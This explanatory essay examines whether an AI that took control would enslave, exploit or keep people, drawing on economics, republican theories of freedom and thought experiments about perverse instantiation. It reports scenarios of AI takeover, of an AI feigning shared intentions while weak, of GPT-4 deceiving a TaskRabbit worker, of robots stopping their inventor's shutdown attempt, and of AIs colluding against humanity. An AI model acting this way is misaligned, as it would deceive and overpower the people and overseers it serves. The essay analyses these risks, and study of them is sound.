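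The AI would also have to build the machines, so the long time horizon that Thompson counts on to protect people could instead endanger them. Suppose construction used up all 100 units that the AI had seized, and the machines then yielded 50 a period. An AI with a δ above 0.8 would be patient enough to wait for the return, so it would replace people. A somewhat less patient AI would go on taxing them.

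Thompson concludes that full predation requires that people can't punish the AI, that they can't leave, and that the AI is impatient. That holds only while people are worth more to the AI than machines would be. If they aren't, full predation no longer requires impatience, and moving to a rival AI offers little protection because the rival would have the same machines.

Thompson does briefly consider an AI that needs nothing from people. It would have little reason to rob them, but its industry might still do them enormous harm, for instance through pollution. He suggests that people could bribe it to cut the harm, provided both sides could define and enforce a deal cheaply enough. He adds that the worse the harm, the stronger people's incentive to find a way to pay. But that incentive doesn't give them anything to pay with. If they did own something the AI wanted, an AI that no one could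 punish might take it.

### Comparative advantage

Thompson expects people to stay useful and explains why in a footnote. The AI might be better than people at making zinc but have more valuable uses for its processing power, such as designing nanomachines. It would then gain more by leaving the zinc to people. This is the principle of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo used in the 19th century to explain why countries trade.

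In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky gives an example with two imaginary countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours of work to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania is worse at both and needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes its own 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes 30 extra buns and trades them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45, and both countries have as much to eat as before. Sylvania gains because it makes only hot dogs, where its disadvantage is smaller.

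So people could be worse than machines at everything and still do useful work. But the principle only compares trading with not trading. As Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* points out, it doesn't determine how the two sides divide the gain. Suppose a machine can do a person's daily work for 50 pence and a day's food costs two pounds. An employer might still hire the person for 50 pence, and both would be better off than without the trade, but the person would still starve without another source of income.

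Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article for the research organisation Epoch AI, explains how wages could fall that far. He starts from a standard formula for an economy's output, Y = A × Lᵃ × Mᵇ, in which A is the level of technology, L is labour and M (in place of his K, to avoid confusion) is physical capital such as factories and railways. In a competitive market, the wage equals the output that one more worker adds, which is

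aA × Lᵃ⁻¹ × Mᵇ.

Since a is less than 1, the wage falls as L rises. AI systems that can do any job count as extra labour, and companies might add them much faster than anyone can build railways. If, for illustration, a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, a hundredfold increase in the labour supply with nothing else changed would cut wages to a tenth of their former level. If capital also grew a hundredfold, wages would still fall to about 40 per cent of that level, because land and other resources stay fixed, which is why the exponents add up to less than 1. Technology would then have to become about two and a half times as productive to bring wages back to where they started.

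Barnett thinks technology could manage this for many years, but not for ever, because innovation has physical limits. He guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and two in three within 100. In the past, he notes, wages couldn't stay below subsistence for long, because workers starved and employers had to pay more for those who were left. If AI systems can replace the dead workers, employers won't have to raise wages. He predicts low wages rather than mass starvation, because people could live on dividends, state benefits or charity. After a takeover, they would have those only if the AI allowed it.

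Yudkowsky compares human workers to horses. After the invention of the car, a horse could still pull a cart, but its work was not always worth the cost of its hay, and owners sent many horses to glue factories. *AGI will not make labor worthless* replies that people are far from perfect substitutes for AI, so they can specialise in ways that horses couldn't. It acknowledges that this is a plausible forecast, not a mathematical guarantee. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that people still keep horses, largely for entertainment, but far fewer than before cars. An AI that kept people for similar reasons might not need as many as the eight billion alive today.

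*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* identifies a more basic problem with the horse analogy, which is that horses never chose to trade with their owners and could not opt out. Ricardo's reasoning assumes that each side owns itself and can therefore refuse a deal that would leave it worse off. The post imagines an evil counterpart of Ricardo's model, in which the ruler of England conquers Portugal and orders everyone there to make wine or cloth. The ruler would still assign the Portuguese whatever work they did comparatively well, but he alone would decide whether they benefited.

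Comparative advantage is therefore compatible with slavery. An owner can use it to decide which slaves to send to the vineyard, but it gives the owner no reason to pay them, or to keep them on the land if the land is worth more than their labour. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* makes a similar point about an AI that values cat videos and can make 500 with the energy a person uses to make one. The AI will trade with people if they already have some protection against seizure, but otherwise it has a strong incentive to take the energy.

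A model by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo offers a way to put an upper limit on what a forced worker would be worth. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) describes a market economy in which computers can do every job if they have enough processing power. No employer in this economy pays a worker more than it would cost to replace her with computing. Her work keeps some value because computing power is still scarce, but labour's share of total income shrinks towards zero.

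Restrepo estimates that matching a human brain takes between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about 10²⁵ to 10²⁸ for eight billion people. He estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ now and perhaps 10⁵⁴ in the very long run. On these rough figures, human brains together still have thousands to millions of times more processing power than all computers, but would eventually make up a negligible share of the total.

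The same limit would apply to a slave-owning AI, although Restrepo isn't writing about slavery. A worker could save the AI at most the computing power and machinery it would otherwise need to do her job, and it would have to feed, house and guard her out of that saving. If wages would fall below subsistence in a free market, as Barnett expects, slaves would cost more to keep than their work was worth.

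Restrepo is more optimistic about wages than Barnett. He argues that if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, workers as a group must end up earning at least as much as before. They could withdraw to a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce, so the wider economy has to offer them at least that much. He accepts that the argument weakens if the zone needs land or energy that the AI economy also wants, though he thinks people would then gain as owners of the land. After a takeover, people might not own the land or be allowed to withdraw.

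He also suggests that some jobs, such as those in hospitality and live performance, might stay human for good, because growth doesn't depend on them and computing power has better uses. But this work has value because people like to buy it from other people, and an AI in control might have no interest in it.

### While an AI still needs human hands

Forced labour makes most economic sense before robots can do the physical work that AI depends on. AI systems run on electricity and chips, and people still mine the materials, build the factories and repair the power lines. An AI that killed everyone before it had enough robots to replace them would soon shut down, and it can't copy robots as easily as software.

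In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect that AI would transform physical production later and more slowly than research. They describe three phases. In the first, AI directs people who do the physical work. In the second, robots controlled by AI replace those workers, and in the third, machines build things atom by atom. The opportunity for forced labour comes in the first phase, but in the *AI 2027* scenario, the people building robot factories at that stage are well-paid volunteers.

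Progress so far fits that order. Tasks people find easy, such as walking or picking up a cup, are often harder to automate than tasks they find hard, such as mathematics, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reports that AI systems have begun to produce original proofs for long-standing mathematical problems, and that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. He expects robots to arrive in large numbers later, once AI can do people's cognitive work.

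Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, uses data on American industry to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. At that rate, output would grow about a thousandfold in ten years. If he is right, an AI's need for human workers could end within years of full automation. But his estimate describes an economy that already runs without people, so it doesn't show how long an AI would depend on human workers before then.

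The need for human labour could last much longer if physical work stays expensive to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes Restrepo's model so that physical tasks can require far more computing power than cognitive ones. People may then keep doing essential physical work for a long time, or for ever if computing power stops growing or some tasks prove impossible to automate. Under these assumptions workers would keep a share of national income, which is encouraging in a free economy, but after a takeover the same need for labour would give an AI a lasting reason to keep slaves.

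An AI with money might not need force to get people to work for it. In a safety test that OpenAI reported in 2023, its model GPT-4 got a worker on the odd-job website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out, by claiming to have poor eyesight. Human testers helped it considerably, so the test is weak evidence of what AI systems can arrange by themselves, but it illustrates that a person can work for an AI without knowing it.

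Paying workers would also have practical advantages over coercing them. A technician forced to maintain a chip factory can spoil a lot of work with one small, deliberate mistake, and it may be hard to prove that she meant it. Guarding workers also takes resources, and human guards might change sides. These problems are less serious in work that is easy to watch and measure, such as digging, but digging is also easier to mechanise than repairing a machine that has broken in an unfamiliar way. Workers who were hard to replace could demand high pay, and Restrepo expects large temporary premiums for people whose jobs computers can't yet do. An AI might use force to avoid paying those premiums, but it would first have to be confident that the workers couldn't shut it down, which they often could while it depended on them for electricity.

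### Would an AI trade with people, avoid them or ignore them?

Another argument, drawn from biology, is that a misaligned AI would probably leave people in peace. Powerful species rarely set out to destroy or subjugate weaker ones. People could wipe out bees but protect them because they pollinate crops. Swimmers usually avoid jellyfish, which is easier than exterminating them, and hardly anyone thinks about plankton. On this view, an AI would most likely cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them. Greater ability would make killing people easier, but it would also make it easier to communicate with them, trade with them or get resources elsewhere.

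Each of these relationships could be worse for the weaker species. Bees are safe because nobody has a cheap substitute for them, but a more capable AI would be better at finding substitutes for people. Cooperation between unequal species can also amount to farming. Battery hens supply eggs in return for food and shelter, and there are billions of them. This would be the closest natural parallel to both enslavement and overpopulation, but it depends on hens producing eggs more cheaply than a machine could.

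Two species can most easily avoid or ignore each other when they need different things. People don't want to build on the open sea, so they can leave jellyfish alone. In Hawking's example, the ants lose their anthill because people want to flood the land it is on. We therefore can't learn much about what happens to species living on land people want by counting the species people leave alone.

The biophysicist Gregory Stock, in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'* (2026), thinks people and AI have different needs. People live in a thin, wet layer on the Earth's surface, while AI "does best in a cold vacuum" and would prefer space. But computers are hard to cool in a vacuum, because there is no air or water to carry the heat away, and the mines and factories an AI would need first are on Earth.

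Even if an AI moved into space, people might not be safe. Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, but Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would still need a reason to spare it. He compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, who doesn't hand $77 to everyone who asks, although $77 is about the same fraction of his $170 billion fortune. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose very little energy by leaving a gap for Earth, but it would still get slightly more by closing the gap. Yudkowsky's comparison rebuts the claim that the size of the solar system is enough to protect people. It doesn't rule out an AI with a small motive to spare them, which is the possibility that Greenblatt relies on.

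Yudkowsky also doubts that AIs would be content with few resources. If an AI escaped to the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, he argues, the company that built it would count it as a failure and build another. Companies would continue until they had an AI that worked hard on difficult problems, because that kind is profitable. This is a reason to expect some AIs to want more resources, though an AI could work hard on a problem without wanting all of the Sun's energy.

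Another possibility is that AIs would respect people's property because they needed property rights themselves. In *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, the economist James Miller (2023) argues that an AI that helped to rob people would set a precedent that newer, stronger AIs might later use against it. He adds that market prices carry information about what things are worth, which could be useful even to a superintelligence. Miller also cites the economist Robin Hanson's remark that people don't murder rich pensioners for their money, even though the pensioners couldn't do much to defend themselves.

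AIs could, however, keep property rights for themselves and leave people out. Miller quotes Yudkowsky's prediction that twenty superintelligences would cooperate with one another but not with humanity, because people couldn't understand a superintelligence's code well enough to join the agreement. Miller thinks it would be especially dangerous if AIs learned to read each other's code while people still couldn't, since the AIs could then make binding alliances. He also warns that one AI might come to dominate all the others. Although he argues that markets could help protect people, he puts humanity's chance of survival at only 10 to 40 per cent.

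If AIs kept to the law, they might still end up owning nearly everything. People would then be in much the same position as in Kulveit and colleagues' account, with property but no labour that anyone needed. If the AIs stopped obeying the law, it is hard to see why they would bother with forced labour. In a comment under *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, the post's author says that a superintelligence would probably not want to trade with people or care enough about their output to force them to work.

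### Do people already serve AI?

Stock offers a different reason why an AI wouldn't enslave people, which is that it wouldn't need to. He imagines an AI of middling intelligence planning to turn people into its servants. It would get them to build power stations and chip factories and to mine rare earths, a job he says is too messy for robots. It would have them carry phones that monitored them and hand over control of their weapons, and it would persuade them that all this was their own idea. Stock points out that people are already doing these things. Many of the brightest neglect their families to make AI more powerful, and countries compete to spend the most money on it.

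The joke works because its list is largely accurate, but the list leaves out who gives the orders. The engineer who works late on a data centre is paid by her employer and can resign. Her employer is building it because customers will pay for what the computers do. By Stock's standard, people also serve wheat, which they plant, water and protect from pests over vast areas, but wheat doesn't direct their work. Work that benefits AI becomes service to AI in a stronger sense only if AI systems direct it for their own purposes and people can no longer stop.

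Stock's account of how people might lose that ability is more worrying, although he doesn't believe in doomsday himself. He imagines a superintelligence that grows tired of its servants and spends a hundred years being as helpful as possible. It becomes people's teacher, protector and lover, and its robots learn to do everything people do. Then it switches itself off. Power, water and transport stop, and within months 95 per cent of the population is dead, because nobody remembers how to live without the machines. The AI switches itself back on and hunts down the survivors.

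The century of waiting would be dangerous even without such a plan, because a long accidental failure of machines that everyone depended on could kill just as many people. A deliberate shutdown also requires that the AI can coordinate every important system in the world, that it is certain it can restart them all, and that nobody has kept a separate power supply or a store of seeds. People could make both the accident and the attack less deadly by keeping some essential services running without AI. In Stock's story, people are useful until the AI's robots can do their work, and the AI doesn't act against them before then.

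## Would people looked after by an all-powerful AI be free?

An AI with no use for people's labour might still keep them and treat them well. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, told *Life* magazine that people might survive only as long as computers allowed it. "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets," he said. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak has said he rather likes the idea.

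The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks that such people would be slaves, however kindly the AI treated them. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, criticises researchers who worry about how to make a superintelligence care about people but not about the power it would have over them. His argument has five steps:

1. People are unfree to the extent that someone else can interfere in their choices at will, even if that never happens.
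2. A superintelligence could interfere in people's choices, and they couldn't stop it.
3. Making it benevolent would change what it wanted to do, but not what it could do.
4. People would therefore be unfree even under a benevolent superintelligence.
5. People should want to be free, so they have a strong reason not to build one.

Sparrow takes step 2 from the researchers he is criticising. He says he struggles to form an opinion on whether superintelligence is coming, but points out that those researchers want it to be friendly because they expect it to defeat any attempt to limit its power. Most of the disagreement is about his definition of freedom and whether losing it would be bad enough to justify step 5.

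### Freedom with and without a master

The definition comes from republicanism, a tradition that goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American Republican Party. The philosopher Philip Pettit, its best-known living defender, restates the definition in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024). On this view, being free means not being subject to anyone else's will. A power to interfere counts as domination only if it is arbitrary, meaning that nothing forces its holder to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people see them.

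The traditional example is a slave with a kindly master. She may do as she likes, but only because he is happy to let her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* adds the case of a slave who gradually learns to read his master's moods. The master interferes with him less and less, but it would be odd to say that the slave was becoming freer.

The main rival view is that people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who made this view famous, compared a free choice to a set of open doors. On his account, slaves whose master leaves them alone have some freedom, although the master could take it away at any time.

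Some defenders of freedom as non-interference say that republicans are only worried about security, and that a kind master is a problem only because he might stop being kind. Republicans reply that a slave whose master was certain to stay kind would be very secure but would still have a master. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, republicans aim to make the master less of a master, rather than a better person.

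If the security reading is right, people would be free under a superintelligence that was certain never to interfere with them. Sparrow's objection would then reduce to the familiar worry that the AI might not stay friendly.

### The pet, the guardian and the rule-bound AI

Being kept comfortable and perfectly happy by an AI wouldn't make people free on either account. Berlin argued, and Pettit agrees, that if freedom only meant getting what you want, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. If the AI locks happy people in, they are as unfree as the miserable captives in Tegmark's zookeeper scenario.

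A pet whose owner leaves every door open is free on the non-interference view, but republicans would say that it still roams only with its owner's permission. Sparrow expects people in the pet's position to pander to the AI, as dogs and cats work to please whoever feeds them. They would fail Pettit's "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Sparrow adds that many women and employees already know what it is like to keep guessing the wishes of someone who can harm them on a whim. If anything, the comparison with pets makes the arrangement sound too pleasant, since owners also decide whether their animals breed and when to have them put down.

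A guardian AI that could stop people doing anything, but never has and never will, is a harder case for republicans. By the standard of non-interference, it takes away no freedom. Pettit compares such power to that of a doorkeeper who leaves every door open but could shut any of them. He calls it standby control and counts it as domination. Yet people's lives might be exactly as they would have been without the guardian, so it is hard to identify anything they have lost except their independence.

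Pettit does allow that domination comes in degrees. One of the things it depends on is how comfortable the more powerful party would be with intruding. An AI that found interference almost unthinkable would therefore dominate people less than one that merely happened to be in a good mood. Sparrow's argument doesn't make use of this scale, and it weakens his case against the most reluctant guardians. People would still have no protection of their own if the guardian changed. (Tegmark's protector god is a different case, because it does intervene in secret. If it misled people about their options, both accounts would count that as interference.)

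The third case is an AI whose power is bound by rules that people can enforce. Such an AI might manage the world's fisheries and fine anyone who exceeds their quota. It would interfere with people more than the silent guardian does, so on the non-interference view they would be less free. Republicans would consider them freer, because people who control the rules have no master. Republicans also think a colony becomes freer when it wins independence from a neglectful empire, even if it then passes more laws than the empire did.

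But could people enforce the rules? *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) describes a hypothetical superintelligence with a limited job, such as checking that countries keep to a treaty. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve it, and its authority lapses unless they renew it. Formally, this resembles the way legislatures control central banks. Politicians aren't experts on monetary policy, but their staff can see whether inflation is on target, and the politicians can question the governor and eventually appoint another. Even if the bank explains its decisions badly, the other checks still work.

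Rost argues that with a superintelligence these checks would all fail together, because each depends on the overseers being able to judge what it is doing. They might not understand its explanations or know what caused the results they see. A legal right to override the AI is of little use to people who can't tell when to use that right or can't make the AI obey. People might also give away their control democratically. If the AI did its first job well, legislatures might vote to give it another, and then another.

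An AI bound by enforceable rules would therefore leave people free in the republican sense, but it may be impossible to bind a superintelligence this way. It is easier to imagine enforcing rules on a system that is better than people at one thing and much worse at most others.

### Don't states already have this power?

No individual can defeat a modern state, which can tax, imprison and conscript its citizens. If having such power over people is enough to enslave them, nearly everyone is a slave already. Van Belle (2026) comes close to making this argument in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*. He calls any explicit limit that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) placed on human freedom a "weaker version of slavery", then remarks that every government limits freedom too. The moral principles he proposes for such an AI are conjecture,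 and he says that no empirical evidence supports them.

Van Belle's phrase covers interference, not domination. It would apply to the fisheries AI, which fines people under rules they control, but not to the guardian, which could do anything to them but never does. Republicans would say the opposite in both cases. They accept that a state strong enough to protect its citizens could also dominate them, and that some states do. They think a state's power is compatible with freedom only if citizens can effectively contest its decisions.

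Sparrow says that a government's power has to be "hostage to reason". It must listen to its citizens and justify what it does, and they must be able to stop it if they aren't convinced. As a last resort, they can overthrow it, as long as it depends on their cooperation. A friendly superintelligence might listen to people more patiently than any government has, but if they rejected its reasons, it could carry on regardless.

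### Could people consent to it?

People might also agree to be looked after. In an example from Pettit, repeated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him not to return them without 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can now frustrate her wishes, but he doesn't dominate her, because he is following her instructions and she can have the keys back a day after asking.

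An AI that people could dismiss at a day's notice would be in Bob's position, but a superintelligence that nobody could dismiss would not, even if every adult on Earth had voted for it. Their consent would make the arrangement less outrageous, but they would have no more control afterwards than if they had refused, and people born later would never have been asked. Pettit holds that an obstacle can reduce someone's freedom even if they welcome it.

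### Could an AI bind itself?

In 458 BC the Romans made Cincinnatus dictator to deal with a military crisis. He ended it in sixteen days and resigned, although he could have stayed in office for six months. Rost uses him as an example of a powerful agent accepting limits, but points out that a Roman dictator lived among people who could punish him for clinging to power. A superintelligence might have no one to fear. It could still accept limits because it valued them, or because it decided that people's trust was worth having. But if it could drop those limits whenever it liked, people would still depend on its will.

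For this reason, Sparrow says an AI would have to be unable to act against people's interests, rather than just never wanting to. Presumably its design would have to make such a desire impossible. He doubts that anyone could impose this limit on a superintelligence, and he warns that a fixed idea of people's interests might be wrong. He also wonders whether an AI with such a limit would be an agent at all.

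The last doubt is the weakest. Luck (2024) replies to Sparrow in *Freedom, AI and God* that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody concludes from this that they aren't agents.

Even if engineers built unbreakable limits into an AI, republicans would disagree about whether its power was still arbitrary. Some say that power stops being arbitrary once publicly known rules reliably constrain it. Others say that the people under it must control it themselves. An AI with public, unbreakable rules that nobody could amend would pass the first test but fail the second. The first test also seems too easy to pass, because reliable rules can still leave people with hardly any choices. An AI whose rules required it to confine people might pass by obeying them.

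### Might it be worth the loss of freedom?

Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, but doubts that this would be so bad. He applies Sparrow's argument to God, who could also interfere at will and whom nobody could overthrow. It then implies that people should want God not to exist, even if God never intervenes. Luck thinks that anyone who hopes there is a God should therefore reject one of the argument's steps. The conclusion won't trouble everyone, since some atheists, such as Christopher Hitchens, have objected to God on much the same grounds.

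Luck would give up the claim that people should want to be completely free. He imagines a future in which AI's inventions have made humanity so decadent that it decides to destroy alien civilisations to protect its own luxury. An AI that could act against people's interests would step in and save the aliens, and Luck prefers it to one that couldn't. He says that people should want as much freedom as is compatible with someone interfering when it is right to do so.

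He offers parents as an everyday example. They dominate their children, and removing all of that power would deprive the children of care and intimacy. But this doesn't show that the domination itself makes family life good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that laws giving children rights were an improvement because they reduced parents' arbitrary power. Courts can also remove children from cruel parents, and children eventually outgrow their parents' control.

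Luck isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to have this power. People would have to decide whether to trust it before they built it, and they might not be able to reverse the decision. Sparrow allows that people should perhaps agree to become an AI's pets in some circumstances, though he thinks the benefits would need to be spectacular. Someone facing extinction might well agree. Step 5 therefore depends not only on whether people would be unfree, but also on what they would get in return and what would happen if they refused.

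### Which outcomes count as enslavement?

| What happens to people | Forced labour? | Interference? | Domination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI makes them mine ore | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| They live happily in a place an AI won't let them leave | No | Yes | Yes |
| A guardian AI could stop them but never does | No | No | Yes |
| An AI applies rules that they can enforce and change | No | Yes, within the rules | No |
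| Nobody needs their work, but nobody can interfere with them at will | No | No | No |

In the narrow sense of enslavement, only the miners are slaves. Someone who thinks of freedom as non-interference could reasonably call the happy captives slaves as well, because the AI is holding them prisoner, but not people whom a guardian leaves alone. On Sparrow's account, the people under the guardian are slaves too.

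His usage obscures large differences between cases. Pettit's examples of domination include an employee whose boss can sack him at will, and few people would call that slavery. The miner and the person under the silent guardian are both at an AI's mercy, but their lives have almost nothing else in common.

The wide sense also makes enslavement much easier to predict, because any survivors of an AI takeover would live under domination for as long as the AI kept its power.

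## How could a harmless-sounding instruction end in captivity if the machine understands it?

An AI that had taken control would have more reason to keep people alive if its objective mentioned them. But in several well-known thought experiments, an objective meant to benefit people ends with them locked up, drugged or rewired. The AI finds the easiest way to satisfy the goal, which sacrifices something nobody thought to mention. When its designers add the missing item, it finds another easy solution that the addition doesn't prevent. Critics have long replied that a machine clever enough to take over the world would know what its designers meant.

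### "Make people smile"

The smiling case grew out of a serious proposal in *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001). Bill Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, doubted that laws could control intelligent machines, because laws are ambiguous and a "super-intelligent lawyer" might find the loopholes. He suggested giving machines emotions instead. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build the trained recogniser into a far more intelligent machine, so that signs of human happiness rewarded what it had just done and signs of unhappiness discouraged it. Hibbard modelled this on a mother's love for her children.

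Yudkowsky objected that the machine could earn far more reward by making things that looked happy than by making people happy. In a 2003 message that Hibbard quoted in his reply, Yudkowsky imagined "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". In his better-known version, the machine covers the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. It would behave well while it was weak, because pleasing people would be its only way to produce smiles.

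Yudkowsky, in *Edge instantiation* (2016), explains why the faces are so small. The machine gets more reward for more smiles, whatever their size. If it halves a face's height, width and depth, it can make eight faces from the material of one. It therefore gets the highest count by making the smallest object that the recogniser still classifies as a smile.

That version leaves no people to hold captive, but captivity becomes possible if the goal is changed to count only smiles on living human faces. In an example from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which John Danaher recounts in a commentary for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, programmers ask an AI to make people smile, expecting it to tell jokes. The AI finds jokes laborious and instead paralyses everyone's facial muscles into permanent smiles. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with the muscles, it stimulates the part of the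 brain that controls them. The AI needs people to stay alive, but it has every reason to stop them from switching off the stimulation.

### "Make people happy"

Because a smile is only a proxy for happiness, someone might make happiness itself the goal. In Bostrom's example, the AI then implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains. Luke Muehlhauser, writing for MIRI, imagined an AI that rewired people to be happiest when sitting quietly in jars, because that might be easier than maintaining a utopia for people as they are. Neither solution accounts for people wanting to be happy about something, such as a friendship or a job done well, and wanting some say in what happens to them.

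Hibbard tried several ways to fix this. In 2004 he proposed that people's agreement should keep correcting how the machine identified who was happy. When a critic raised the pleasure-centre problem in 2006, Hibbard answered that happiness can take a form other than "drug-induced ecstasy", citing psychologists' distinction between pleasure and *eudaimonia*, roughly the fulfilment of living well. By 2008 his goal for the machine had become people's "long-term life satisfaction".

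Hibbard (2012) acknowledged his own mistake in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, accepting that the AI would maximise its reward by modifying people so that they were easier to satisfy. He still rejected the smiley-face argument, and now called it moot. His patches had improved the machine's measure of satisfaction, but even a perfect measure gives a high reading when something has reduced what people need to be satisfied. People would end up like Berlin's contented prisoner, except that the machine holding them captive would have reduced their needs.

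### "Keep people safe"

Yudkowsky writes that optimising for as much safety as possible "will drive human freedom to zero". An AI that counted only deaths and injuries would improve its score a little with each ban, first on cars, then on ladders, then on stairs. Because its objective doesn't include freedom, it would have no reason to stop. Confining people to padded cells with good medical care would score very well on this objective.

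The natural patch is to add freedom to the objective, but the programmers would also have to get its weight right. Let *f* stand for how free people are, from 0 for complete confinement to 1 for ordinary life, and suppose that danger rises in step with *f*. An AI that counts only danger gives every outcome the score −*f*, which is highest at 0. Now suppose the programmers add a reward for freedom with a weight of *w*, so that the score becomes

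*w*√*f* − *f*.

This score is highest when *f* = *w*²/4. With a weight of 2, the AI leaves people to live ordinary lives. With a weight of 1, it allows them a quarter of their freedom, and with a weight of 0.2, a hundredth. The formula is only an illustration. Mentioning freedom prevents total confinement, but people could still end up with very little of it.

The programmers would also need a way to measure freedom. If the AI measured it by how often people got what they asked for, it could score well by persuading or drugging them into asking for nothing dangerous. The robots in Williamson's "With Folded Hands" do much the same. Their inventor, Sledge, sees what his directive to guard men from harm has led to and tries to destroy the machinery that controls them. They stop him and operate on his brain, after which he cheerfully denies having invented them. The robots could understand Sledge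 and still have a reason to stop him, because if he succeeded, nobody would be guarding people from harm as the directive requires.

### Why patching doesn't work

These stories are all cases of what Bostrom calls perverse instantiation. Yudkowsky uses the term edge instantiation for his explanation of why it should happen so regularly. He argues that the highest-scoring solution tends to lie at an extreme edge of what is possible, so an AI that searches for the highest score will keep finding bizarre solutions. If vague goals were the only problem, an AI would sometimes choose a bizarre interpretation but often a normal one. Yudkowsky credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the underlying observation that maximising some features of a solution tends to push the unspecified features to extremes.

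He uses the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice to show how a patch that rules out one extreme solution can lead an AI to another. Someone tells an AI to fill a cauldron, expecting it to fetch four buckets of water and stop. If its objective rewards more water, it floods the building. The programmers then forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms, so it uses its 50 kilograms to build helpers, which build more helpers and flood the building again.

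An AI can overdo a task even when its objective has a limit. The programmers could give it a score of 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets and 0 otherwise, so extra water adds nothing. But the AI can't be completely sure that the cauldron is full or will stay full. If building more helpers would raise the probability from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent, an AI that maximises its expected score will build them. Bostrom makes the same argument about an AI that has to produce a million paperclips and goes on making more in case it has miscounted. Telling it to stop at 95 per cent certainty might not help, he argues, because it could still reach that level by a method no person would think of.

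Adding conditions to an instruction eventually fails because people care about so many things. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a device that brings about any outcome the user can describe. A man in a wheelchair uses it to get his mother out of a burning building, asking for her to be as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. He could also specify that she be unhurt and not traumatised, and how much harm to other people or the family dog he would accept in return, but a human rescuer would need none of these instructions.

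According to Yudkowsky, designers could avoid this outcome by building an AI whose objective covers everything people value, one that doesn't search so hard for the highest score, or one that prefers solutions with few side effects. In 2016 he thought all of these were unsolved problems, and that a quick patch to the objective wouldn't substitute for solving one of them.

Edge instantiation therefore depends on how a system chooses what to do, as well as on what its objective leaves out. People asked to fill a cauldron do it the usual way, without comparing every possible method, which is why vague requests seldom cause disasters. An AI that had learned to do things the usual way could also cope with vague requests, at least until it was given a task that had no usual way.

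### Could something so clever be so stupid?

Hibbard objected in 2006 that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, its recogniser would be better than people at reading faces and wouldn't be fooled by tiny pictures of smiley faces. On this view, a machine capable of taking over the galaxy could hardly miss a difference that is obvious to a child.

*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) develops this into an argument that the scenarios contradict themselves. Its maverick nanny is an AI that sets out to maximise human pleasure and puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore argues that any intelligent system would know its reasoning can go wrong, because its concepts have fuzzy boundaries, some of its probabilities are off, and it has to cut its searches short. If its programmers tell it that the drip is the opposite of what they intended, that is excellent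 evidence that its reasoning has failed somewhere. To carry on, the nanny would have to treat its conclusions as beyond question, an assumption Loosemore calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, while knowing that they aren't. He expects that a machine built on this doctrine would notice the contradiction and redesign itself.

He also thinks the scenarios assume an old-fashioned kind of AI, in which one explicit goal statement controls everything and an error in that statement is fatal. He contrasts it with systems that choose an action by balancing many weak constraints at once. A single mistake would matter little in such a system, because the rest of its knowledge would count against a ridiculous plan. As of 2014, nobody had built a generally intelligent machine of the first kind, while humans were working examples of the second.

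Steven Pinker similarly mocks the idea of an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains but so dim that it causes havoc through elementary misunderstandings. He says that balancing conflicting goals is part of intelligence. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell also doubts that a machine could surpass people in general intelligence while lacking their common sense.

This question is a good objection to any story in which the AI misunderstands what people want. It also explains why such stories seem absurd to many people at first. An AI that could plan to secretly rewire eight billion brains would have to understand people extremely well.

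### Knowing what people want without wanting it

Bostrom agrees that the AI would understand. In a passage Danaher quotes in the IEET commentary, Bostrom writes that its goal "is to make us happy, not to do what the programmers meant". It would care about the programmers' intentions only because knowing them could be useful, for instance to pretend to share them while it was still weak.

MIRI's 2017 research agenda compares the problem to human evolution. People evolved to enjoy sex because it leads to reproduction. Biologists understand this and still use contraceptives, because they don't share the "aim" of the process that shaped them.

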